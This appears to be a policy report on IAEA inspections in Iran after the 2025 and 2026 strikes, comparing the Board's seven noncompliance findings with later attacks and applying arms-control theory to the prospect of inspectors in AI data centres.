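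| Period | Undamaged facilities inspected | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| July to late August 2025 | None | Suspension law |
| Late August to mid-November 2025 | 7 of 13 | Cairo agreement, 9 September |
| Mid-November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 5 more, making 12 of 13 | Board resolution, 20 November; Iran cancels the agreement |
| 28 February to end of May 2026 | None | American and Israeli attack |
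| Early June 2026 | Bushehr only (1–3 June) | Board resolution, 10 June |
| Mid-June to early September 2026 | None | US–Iran memorandum, then renewed fighting |
| September to November 2026 | Bushehr only (12–15 September) | Referral to the Security Council, 9 September |

Grossi and Araghchi, the Iranian foreign minister, signed the Cairo agreement on 9 September 2025. It set out procedures for inspecting all declared facilities and material, including the bombed plants, and Iran agreed to supply the missing report on those plants. In World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Grossi said that Iran would follow its "recently adopted internal procedures" when granting access, and that the agreement did not change either side's rights under the safeguards agreement.

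It worked for the easier inspections. In November Grossi told the Board that Iran had let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, and added, "This is welcome" (quoted in IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*). But Iran had sent no report on the bombed plants. According to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025), the Agency found that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement itself.

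On 20 November the Board called on Iran to provide information about its uranium "without delay". Nineteen governments voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and 12 abstained. Iran told Grossi the same day that the Cairo agreement was terminated, and Araghchi blamed the resolution, but he exaggerated its effect. Iran was not carrying out the agreement at the bombed plants, and Davenport notes that it had already announced that the agreement was void and had merely not notified the Agency. Iran also kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites after the vote. They reached five more over the next three months, and by late February the only one they had not visited was a power station in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material in it.

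### The bombed sites

Iran gave its reasons for refusing access to the bombed plants in letters that the IAEA summarised in its report of 27 February 2026. On 2 February Iran wrote that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats "would create the necessary conditions for further cooperation". Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its obligations conditional on the end of "perceived threats". He was probably right legally, because the safeguards agreement has no such condition. But the threats were real. The United States was sending more forces to the Persian Gulf at the time, and it attacked 25 days after his reply.

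The enrichment plant at Isfahan is the best case for comparing Iran's behaviour before and after an attack. Iran declared the plant to the Agency on 12 June 2025, the day of the noncompliance finding, and agreed that inspectors could visit at once. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled because of the bombing. Since then Iran has not told the Agency exactly where the plant is. In February 2026 the Agency offered to examine the plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, where rubble and unexploded bombs would not be in the way. By November the Agency still did not know the plant's location.

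Iran's silence about the plant's location is what one would expect from a government afraid of being bombed, since an attacker would want that information more than almost anything else in the file. A government hiding working centrifuges would also keep quiet, but it probably would not have declared the plant and accepted a visit. This argument would be stronger if the inspectors had arrived and Iran had let them in.

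By the Agency's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the June 2025 war began. The Agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. It no longer knows how much remains, in what form or where. Satellite pictures in early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, and the Agency asked to check the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had also been attacked.

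### The war of February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, a day after Grossi sent his report to the Board. Israel's attack in June 2025 also came a day after the noncompliance finding, but there is little reason to suspect a connection this time, because the report was a routine one for the Board's March meeting and contained no new finding against Iran. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that the United States had known Israel was going to attack and expected Iran to hit American forces in return.

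Two days earlier, Grossi had attended a diplomatic meeting to advise on verification. An official familiar with the talks told Davenport (2026, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*) that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was within reach. Trump said he was "not happy" with the way Iran was negotiating, and American officials later complained that Iran had insisted on enrichment and refused to discuss missiles. Technical talks were due in Vienna the following week. Iran had therefore been willing to offer more inspection even after one bombing campaign, at least as part of a deal, and the second campaign began while that offer was still open.

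The attackers made even less use of the inspectors' work than in 2025. Michael Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, did not mention the Agency in the American Article 51 letter (US Mission to the UN, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026). He called the operation the latest stage of a conflict already under way, and cited Iranian attacks going back to 1979. He also wrote that Iran was building missiles to shield its efforts to reconstitute its nuclear programme. The Greek journalist Nikos Meletis quotes Israel's letter, signed by Sa'ar, at length in *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026). In the quoted passages, Sa'ar argued that Iran was covertly speeding up its work on nuclear weapons and would soon have been beyond the reach of effective defence. He cited Iran's violations of a 2015 Security Council resolution, but no report by the inspectors.

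On the day of the attack, Israel's representative told the Security Council that Iran had fortified its nuclear facilities instead of allowing the Agency to inspect them, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. The UN's summary of the American speech mentions Iran's nuclear ambitions but not the Agency. The Israeli charge was accurate for the bombed plants but misleading, because Iran had admitted inspectors to nearly every undamaged site, and they had been working at the bombed plants until Israel attacked in June. Israel was defending a second attack by citing a loss of access that the first had led to.

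Russia's representative replied that the Agency had never reported that Iran might be developing nuclear weapons. That was wrong, because Grossi's May 2025 report described a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s, but Russia had a better case about the present. On 2 March Grossi told reporters that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons", and the next day he told CNN that Iran had not been days or weeks from a bomb. Grossi's assessment is weaker evidence than ElBaradei's similar one about Iraq in 2003, because ElBaradei's inspectors had just visited 141 sites, while Grossi's had not entered an Iranian enrichment plant for more than eight months. Even so, the attackers had no support from the Agency for the claim that a weapon was imminent.

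Other evidence also weighed against that claim. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) finds no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or was digging up its uranium, and concludes that Iran would have needed longer to build a bomb than before the June strikes. An American official told reporters on the day of the attack that the short-term threat came from Iran's conventional missiles. The Association opposed the war, but its assessment relied partly on the administration's own statements.

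The United States argued that its February attack continued the war of June 2025. If so, it did not have to show that Iran's nuclear programme had changed since then, and no inspection report could have removed the justification. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) rejects this argument, because the laws governing conduct in a war can apply even if nobody had the right to start it. A ceasefire had also stopped the fighting between Iran and the United States in June 2025, so the article treats the February attack as a new use of force that needed its own justification.

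### After the second attack

The first days of bombing killed Khamenei and other leaders. Grossi said on 2 March that no nuclear facility had been hit, but by the end of the month satellite pictures showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The Agency stopped its inspections on 28 February, as it had the previous June.

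Inspectors had less access to undamaged sites after the second war than after the first. They had returned to Bushehr within about ten weeks of the first war and to the Tehran laboratories by November. After the second, they returned only to Bushehr, on 1–3 June. The IAEA wrote in its June report that Iran had supplied no information about any of its other declared facilities since February. The bombing had not made the research reactors and laboratories in Tehran more suspicious. Danger from the fighting may explain their closure at first. Over a longer period, the likelier reason is that Iran was reluctant to admit inspectors during a war in which it expected further attacks.

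On 10 June 2026 the Board passed another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, telling Iran to declare what remained of its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Reuters, in Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), warned that the resolution could complicate negotiations to end the war. But a week later the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding with 14 points, which Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes as broad agreements in principle.

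The two sides soon disagreed about what the memorandum meant for inspectors. On 24 June, Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)), while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant access (The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). Then the fighting resumed. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Najafi, told the Board that the United States had broken the memorandum after three weeks, bombed safeguarded facilities again and reimposed a naval blockade (Najafi's *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026)).

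Iran's response to the memorandum is little evidence of how it would respond to a promise it believed. Iran was refusing access while the memorandum was still in force, which casts doubt on its stated motive. But it had little reason to trust a week-old promise from a government that had twice attacked it during negotiations, and by Iran's account the promise soon failed.

### The referral and the plea of impossibility

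By September 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany had decided that waiting was useless. The Board had put off referring Iran to the Security Council in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026. In a statement published by the UK government, the four countries said that this patience had not improved cooperation at any step. That is true of the bombed plants and the uranium, but access to undamaged facilities did improve for a time. The number that inspectors had reached rose from three to 12 between September 2025 and February 2026, and fell back only after the United States and Israel attacked.

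The Board voted 23 to three for referral on 9 September, with eight abstentions and one country not voting (Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*). China, Russia and Niger voted against. Inspectors still had some access after the referral, and three days later they began a four-day visit to Bushehr.

Before the vote, Najafi had argued that Iran had neither stopped nor suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 allows a state to suspend a treaty if something indispensable for carrying it out has disappeared or been destroyed. Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. He also pointed out that the Agency had been the first to stop inspections, on the ground that they were unsafe.

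Iran's plea of impossibility does not fit what it did, although it is fair to ask why the Agency may leave because of danger while Iran may not close a site for the same reason. Parliament had passed a law whose title obliged the government to suspend cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with Najafi's claim that Iran had suspended nothing. Nothing physical prevents Iran from reporting on its uranium or giving the address of the Isfahan plant. Iran may think these disclosures are dangerous, but that would be a security objection rather than a reason it cannot make them.

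In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), the four Western governments accepted in their reply that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said the Agency saw "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors away from the bombed plants. That assessment covers radiation and unstable buildings, but not the danger of another attack, which the United States, one of the four governments, was threatening.

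Iran made that danger its main argument in the autumn. In November it told the Agency that even discussions about resuming inspections could not go ahead amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Newsday, 2026). Iran also repeated its commitment to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. The Agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" and said it could return at short notice. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). By then the Agency had gone about 17 months without checking uranium that it would normally verify every month.

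### Fear of leaks

Iran also says that inspections could help an attacker. In its November letter to the Agency, it complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. It asked the Agency to keep the Agency's work confidential and make sure that nobody disclosed or exploited what inspectors learned. Iran has gone further in public, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026), claiming that Grossi passed sensitive information to the United States and Israel and that governments want inspections during the war to gather intelligence for new attacks.

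Rahman gives no evidence for the charge against Grossi, and a charge that serious needs some. The reward suggests that Washington lacked information it wanted, which would be odd if Grossi were already supplying it. The reward itself is a better reason to worry, because it gives anyone with access to the Agency's files an incentive to sell what they know. Agency documents do leak, and Iran itself has obtained confidential ones.

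A new inspection would give an attacker more useful information than earlier inspections did. In June 2025 Natanz and Fordow were well known, and Israel had agents inside both. By late 2026 outsiders did not know the facts most useful to an attacker, such as where the Isfahan plant was, which centrifuges had survived, and whether Iran had moved any uranium. An inspector who reported these facts to the Board would also be giving them to the United States, which was at war with Iran.

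The Agency responded in November by proposing gradual steps, the Associated Press reported. In principle, such steps could let Iran disclose the less dangerous information first. For instance, Iran could report how much uranium it still had without saying where, and the Agency could verify the quantity later. That would not satisfy the safeguards agreement, which gives inspectors the right to check material in place, but it would show whether Iran was willing to disclose any information that could not be used for targeting.

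### Attack, censure or bargaining

Iran had cut inspectors' access before anyone bombed its nuclear plants, so the attacks cannot explain all of its behaviour. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places, in February 2006, the month the Board voted to report it to the Security Council. It later resumed applying the Protocol, then stopped again in February 2021, when it also ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops. In June 2022 the Board censured Iran over the undeclared sites, and Iran took down 27 of the Agency's cameras. After another censure that November, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow. It responded to the noncompliance finding of June 2025 with the new plant at Isfahan and better centrifuges at Fordow.

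This record supports the view that Iran retaliates when the Board censures it. But its earlier reprisals mostly removed extra monitoring or expanded enrichment, and they left in place the basic inspections the Agency used to count uranium at declared plants. The Agency could therefore still verify about 98 per cent of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, after nearly two decades of disputes. It has not been able to verify any of that stock since the bombing. Iran's past conduct suggests that if nobody had attacked after the Board passed its resolution that June, inspectors would have kept counting the uranium and would probably have seen the new plant the next day.

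The 2021 cuts are a weaker comparison than the others because Iran was already acting out of fear and anger about attack, as well as bargaining, before the first air strike. Parliament ordered the cuts to obtain relief from American sanctions, but it did so days after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's early weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for the killing.

The later resolutions had less effect than either side claimed. In November 2025 Iran cancelled an agreement but let inspectors into more undamaged sites. In June 2026 it signed the memorandum with Washington a week after the Board's vote, and in September it admitted inspectors to Bushehr three days after the referral. Access to Bushehr was easy to concede, because the reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 per cent and inspectors can learn little from it about a weapons programme.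 Even so, Iran could have withdrawn this access at once if it had wanted to punish the Board. The two large falls in access came with the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, and no vote was followed by a comparable fall.

Bargaining explains more of why access has not returned. Rahman reports that Iran will not negotiate with the United States about its nuclear programme until the war formally ends and Washington agrees to its terms on lifting the blockade, paying reparations and releasing frozen assets. The money has no connection with the safety of inspectors. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, also ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened facilities for as long as the Agency refused to condemn the strikes (PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026)). He insisted that Iran had no objection to inspectors as such and that the suspension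 was a wartime security measure. But a condemnation would not protect any facility from American bombs, so grievance, or a wish to make another attack politically harder, explains this demand better than fear of what inspectors might see.

Fear also doesn't explain Iran's silence about the highly enriched uranium well, if most of it is where outsiders think it is. The Arms Control Association believes it is probably buried in the Isfahan tunnels. According to CNN's account of a classified briefing, the top American general told members of Congress that the storage areas there were too deep for even the largest American bunker buster, and that the bombers had aimed at the entrances. By confirming that the uranium was still there, Iran would reveal little that an enemy did not already assume. Iran might, however, fear a ground raid or have moved some of the material, and either would make the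 truth dangerous to reveal. It may also find the doubt useful in bargaining, because Trump has insisted that Iran give up the uranium, and Iran can demand more in return for material that nobody else can count or find.

On 7 December 2026 Eslami said there were no inspectors in Iran and the supreme leader had not authorised talks (PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)). He also said Iran's own experts could rebuild the damaged installations. If they do so before inspectors return, the Agency will have to establish both what happened to the old material and equipment and what Iran has built since.

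## How often a noncompliance finding has been followed by an attack

The Board has made only seven noncompliance findings in its history, and most were not followed by an attack. One exception was the finding against Iran in June 2025, when Israel bombed the country the day after the Board's vote.

### Seven findings in 34 years

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, traced the cases up to 2011. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, covers the same cases. Findlay dates the Iraq vote to 15 July 1991, but the resolution is dated 18 July. Neither author gives a vote count for Libya.

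| Finding | For–against–abstaining | Who asked for it | Report to the Security Council | Attack within two years | Did the attacker cite it? | Cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 18 July 1991 | 31–1–3 | 17 states, including the Council's five permanent members | At once | US-led strikes, January 1993; US strike, June 1993 | No, other grounds | Rose under Council orders, with much obstruction |
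| Romania, 17 June 1992 | No vote; chair's statement | Romania asked for the inspection | For information only | None | – | Rose |
| North Korea, 1 April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Followed a report by Blix | At once | None | – | Fell |
| Libya, March 2004 | No count given | Followed Libya's own disclosure | For information only | None | – | Rose |
| Iran, 24 September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Britain, France, Germany | February 2006 | None | – | Fell in part |
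| Syria, 9 June 2011 | 17–6–11 | United States and 12 others | At once | Israeli strikes, 2013 | No | Stayed low under Assad |
| Iran, 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | United States, Britain, France, Germany | September 2026 | Israel and the United States, June 2025 and February 2026 | Israel, briefly, in 2025 | Fell sharply |

The table omits repeat findings, such as those the Board made on North Korea in 1994 and 2003. It also omits the resolutions criticising Iran that the Board began to pass in June 2020, because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, they contained no formal finding.

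Attacks followed three of the seven findings within two years, but in two of those cases they had other causes. In January 1993 the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq after it had barred UN inspectors from flying in on their own aircraft and had moved missiles into a zone the three countries patrolled. That dispute did concern inspections, but it arose some eighteen months after the Board's vote. The American strike in June 1993 was a reprisal for a plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush. Israel's strikes on Syria in 2013 targeted weapons it believed were bound for Hezbollah. Only the 2025 attack on Iran fits the feared pattern of a finding leading to an attack, and even in that case Israel put little emphasis on the finding.

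In Iraq and Syria, bombing of nuclear sites also came before the finding. American and allied aircraft hit Iraq's nuclear plants during the Gulf War. Inspectors then exposed the country's secret programme, using powers that the UN Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, almost four years before the IAEA Board found Syria in noncompliance.

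The raid on Syria made the inspectors' work harder. When they reached the site, near Deir ez-Zor, in June 2008, Syria had already razed the ruins and put up a new building. It said the old one had been a missile plant, and refused to show them the debris. The Agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten peace. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the finding, which does not fit UNIDIR's statement that every finding passed by an overwhelming majority. The Council took no action on the finding.

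Later evidence has supported the Agency's judgement. After Bashar al-Assad fell, Syria's new authorities took inspectors to Deir ez-Zor and a second, undisclosed site in August 2026. Grossi said there had been a near-complete reactor at Deir ez-Zor (Hürriyet Daily News, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). The Agency told member states that it had resolved all its outstanding questions (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*). On 9 September the Board unanimously recorded that Syria had remedied its breaches (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, Esed rejimi döneminden kalan Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*), and on the same day it referred Iran to the Council.

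### North Korea, and Iran the first time

North Korea is the clearest case of a finding without an attack. In 1992 inspectors analysed its plutonium and found that the dates did not match its declaration. Blix asked to examine two suspected waste sites. In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite pictures of one site, which was the first time it had received such intelligence. North Korea called the pictures fake. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March, almost three weeks before the finding, and suspended the withdrawal in June.

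Cooperation then got worse. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing how much plutonium it had made. The Board suspended most technical assistance on 10 June, and North Korea left the Agency three days later. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor that month but chose to negotiate. In October the United States and North Korea agreed on a freeze, which inspectors monitored until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

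A government may shut inspectors out after a noncompliance finding even if nobody has attacked it, as North Korea did. North Korea was probably hiding plutonium, and Findlay describes how it had delayed its safeguards agreement for years, so fear of bombing is not needed to explain why it shut them out. But it defied the inspectors, built a bomb and has not been attacked, and other governments could conclude that they can do the same.

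The first noncompliance finding against Iran did not lead to an attack either, although some officials had wanted to keep that possibility open. John Bolton, a senior State Department official in 2003, wrote in his memoirs that he wanted the case sent to the Security Council that year. He was not confident that the Council would act, but he saw the referral as political cover, writing that "at least we could check the IAEA/UN box" and then do whatever was needed to stop Iran.

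Findlay reports that, according to ElBaradei's sympathisers, he avoided the word "non-compliance" because he wanted to leave time for diplomacy and prevent hasty action by the Security Council or an attack by the United States or Israel. He had just failed to prevent the invasion of Iraq. If his sympathisers are right, the fear of attack affected how the Agency reported as well as how states cooperated. After the non-compliance finding in 2005, Iran stopped allowing only the extra inspections it had accepted voluntarily.

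### Romania and Libya

Two governments drew findings on themselves. In April 1992 Romania's new leaders asked the Agency for a special inspection, one outside the normal routine, because they had discovered that scientists under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had secretly separated plutonium in 1985. The amount was about 100 milligrams. The Agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so Romania had made

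8,000,000 mg ÷ 100 mg = 80,000

times too little. Blix still called it noncompliance, arguing that small quantities did not excuse a state from observing its agreement. The Board was satisfied that Romania had put things right and had the matter reported to the Security Council "for information purposes". ElBaradei later wrote that the new government had wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further. The finding cost it nothing because it had accused its predecessor.

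Libya was a harder case because Muammar Gaddafi admitted the violations himself. On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, he announced that Libya would give up its unconventional weapons programmes. Libya had worked on uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained documents on designing and building a nuclear weapon. The British and US governments at first planned to ship the sensitive equipment to the United States without involving the Agency. Libya insisted on a role for the inspectors, and ElBaradei won agreement that they would finish their measurements before anything left the country.

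In March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, the Board found Libya in noncompliance but praised its cooperation. As it had with Romania, the Board reported the finding to the Security Council for information only. According to Findlay, Libya had the Iraqi precedent in mind and wanted reassurance that no Council member would treat the referral as a basis for military action. Libya cooperated despite this concern. The Board could not bind the Council, but the Council's five permanent members also sat on the Board and had at least acquiesced in reporting the finding for information only.

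The bargain worked for some years. Washington began lifting sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Libya joined the Security Council in January 2008, and that September the Agency reported that Libya had given inspectors prompt access beyond what its agreements required. Pierre Goldschmidt, who preceded Heinonen as head of safeguards, cites the case in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* as proof that a finding need not bring penalties.

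In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him in October. The attackers did not rely on the 2004 noncompliance finding, and the war had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Yet within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. Iran's leaders drew a similar lesson.

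The charge that Libya was disarmed so that it could be attacked is historically weak. Nobody in 2003 was planning the later uprising, and Libya had only an early-stage enrichment plant to give up, not a bomb. But Gaddafi had opened his country to inspectors and mended relations with the West, and within a decade some of the same governments were bombing his forces. They also knew, partly through the inspectors' work, that he could not respond with a nuclear weapon. Other governments therefore cite Libya mainly as a warning about giving up a deterrent. The case is relevant to inspection because inspectors usually confirm that the deterrent is gone.

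### South Korea and Egypt

In 2004 and 2005 the Agency reported failures by two states that were on good terms with the United States, and the Board did not find either noncompliant.

South Korea told the Agency in August 2004 that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier. Inspectors then learned of other unreported work, including plutonium experiments in the early 1980s. The government said it had known about none of this. Egypt had failed to report imported uranium, nuclear facilities and uranium irradiation experiments, some of them up to 40 years old. Safeguards staff had noticed signs of this in scientific publications. ElBaradei called South Korea's failures a matter of "serious concern" and Egypt's a matter of "concern". The Board ended each discussion with a summary by its chair rather than a resolution.

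Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department at the time, calls both decisions unfortunate precedents and says politics at least partly motivated the one on South Korea. He argues that failures must count as noncompliance if they last for years or are deliberately concealed. South Korea had refused to let inspectors visit its laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003, and in 1999 it had not admitted to separating plutonium. The Board could have reported both states for information only, as it had just done with Libya.

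Peter Jenkins, Britain's representative on the Board in those years, defends it in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He thinks the Agency's Statute requires governors to judge whether a violation has implications for international peace and security, a judgment inspectors cannot make for them. In South Korea the amounts of nuclear material were small, the work had stopped, and there was no evidence that the government wanted a weapon. A strict definition of noncompliance might also let governors ignore a dangerous case that fell outside it.

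Jenkins is persuasive about the danger, since neither country turned out to have a bomb programme. But he concedes that a formal finding on South Korea would have been useful because it would have set a lower threshold for later cases, which is much of Goldschmidt's argument. The American position also looks inconsistent, because the US ambassador argued at the Board that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting to the Council while the United States was pressing for Iran's referral. South Korea lobbied against a referral because it did not want to be classed with Iran and North Korea.

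The Board has mostly reserved noncompliance findings for suspected weapons programmes, so a finding now marks a state as dangerous even when it cites only a failure to answer questions. If the Board also made findings against friendly states for modest violations, a finding would be weaker evidence of a state's intentions and less useful to an attacker.

### Attacks that did not wait for inspectors

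On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards, without any finding that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board condemned the attack five days later, and Security Council Report lists the resulting document under Israel's name among the IAEA's referrals to the Security Council. Iraq continued to admit inspectors to its declared sites while secretly building a weapons programme elsewhere.

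Israel also gave inspectors no chance to examine the Syrian reactor before destroying it in 2007. It had warned the United States about the building in 2006, but the United States did not share its information with the Agency until April 2008. ElBaradei complained that the delay made his inspectors "look like fools".

In the third case, the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian government sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a suspected chemical weapons attack in the town of Douma. The three governments had already blamed Assad for the attack. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons were just arriving in Damascus when the strikes took place, and they reached Douma a week later.

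In these cases the attackers acted on their own intelligence or judgement, so keeping inspectors out would not have protected Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007. A government that trusts its own evidence may have a reason to strike before an inspection, since inspectors could report something less damning or create pressure to wait.

### What the attacked states had in common

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all hostile to Israel and on bad terms with the United States, had no nuclear weapons, and had no ally willing to fight for them. All three were within reach of Israeli or American aircraft. Several of these conditions were missing elsewhere. North Korea had a treaty with China and artillery within range of Seoul. Romania's new government wanted to join the West, and Gaddafi's Libya had made a deal with Western governments. South Korea and Egypt were American partners.

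Hostility between states can make both a finding and an attack more likely, because rival governments supply intelligence to the inspectors, draft the resolutions and lobby for votes. The Board's criteria also overlap with what an attacker would look for. According to Jenkins, all five findings before 2010 involved deliberate concealment and some ground for suspecting that the state wanted the capacity to make material for weapons. Findings and attacks would therefore tend to fall on the same states even if findings had no influence on attackers.

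Comparing Iran in 2005 with Iran in 2025 removes some of this difficulty. The Board found it in noncompliance in both years, under the same supreme leader and with the same main accusers. Its nuclear plants went almost twenty years without an air attack after the first finding, but were attacked within a day of the second. By then Iran had far more enriched uranium and much weaker defences. These changes explain the difference better than the finding does, though the two periods also differed in many other ways, including who governed the United States and Israel.

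Seven findings are too few to establish how often an attack follows. If they were independent trials, three attacks would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 10 and 82 per cent. For attacks in which the attacker cited the finding, which happened once, the range is from under 1 to 58 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because Iran appears twice and the same few governments carried out the attacks, so the trials are not independent. Isolating the effect of a finding would require comparing hostile states with similar programmes that differed only in whether the Board had voted. The closest cases without a vote are Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel attacked both.

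## Whether fear of attack would keep out AI inspectors

Seven noncompliance findings are too few to predict how governments would treat inspectors of a new technology. No treaty yet provides for inspectors in AI data centres, so no state has had to decide whether to admit an AI verifier (an outside inspector, agency or device that checks whether a state keeps an agreement on AI development). But political scientists have studied why states refuse inspection, and researchers have drafted detailed plans for inspecting AI.

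### Access that is too dangerous to give

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons and let inspectors check, even though arms races are expensive and they should often prefer such a deal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this by a transparency–security trade-off, in which access that is sufficient to show compliance may also expose a state to attack. For example, an inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also sees how the base is guarded and what else is in it.

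In their model, one state could arm in secret and its rival could monitor it. They measure access by τ, the chance that monitoring would reveal a secret arms effort in any one period. An agreement requires τ to be high enough to deter cheating. This minimum is higher if the state could arm faster or would gain more by arming. But τ also has a maximum, above which the rival would learn so much that it would do better by attacking. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of access will satisfy both states and they make no agreement.

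The ceiling is the highest τ for which

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the total value of what the two states are disputing, counted as one unit per period, where δ is the weight they give to the next period. The left-hand side is the combined amount they could get by breaking the agreement. The 1 is the value of the current period, which passes before either state can act. W(τ) is what the rival expects from a conflict, given what it has learned through its access. The inspected state could shut the inspectors out and arm at a cost of k. It would succeed within a period with probability λ and then expect N from a conflict; if it failed, it would get V, its payoff without an agreement. More access raises W(τ), and once the left side is larger than the right, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the agreement.

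The trade-off is mild when inspectors need to visit only a few large plants with little else in them, but severe when the banned work is small in scale, looks like civilian work, or is done near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

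Their historical evidence is good. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, and those limits would have required inspectors. British ministers opposed inspection partly because it would reveal how low their stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". They feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it, so a state can see inspectors as dangerous even if it does not expect to be bombed.

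Coe and Vaynman are less convincing when they claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted any inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. In 1991 Iraq had weapons programmes to hide. By early 2003 inspectors could enter every site they asked to see, but the United States still invaded. The argument better fits the disputes of the 1990s, when the Special Security Organization both guarded Saddam and concealed his weapons work.

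The theory also leaves out much of what happened in Iraq and Iran. It covers information that makes an attack more effective, but not findings that help to justify one. In the basic model, monitoring never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished. The 6,500 missing munitions that Blair cited were close to such a false alarm, since they were a product of Iraq's poor records. A state with poor records therefore has more to fear from inspectors than the model implies.

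Factors other than fear also affect whether states accept inspection. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman has since argued in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Romania after Ceaușescu and Syria after Assad are loosely consistent with this.

### Refusal that invites attack

A state that keeps inspectors out may be in more danger than one that lets them in. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if rivals could see perfectly whether a state was arming, the threat of preventive war would deter it from trying, and there would be peace. If they cannot see, the state may be tempted to arm secretly before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Israel followed similar reasoning when it complained about Iran's closed nuclear sites in February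 2026.

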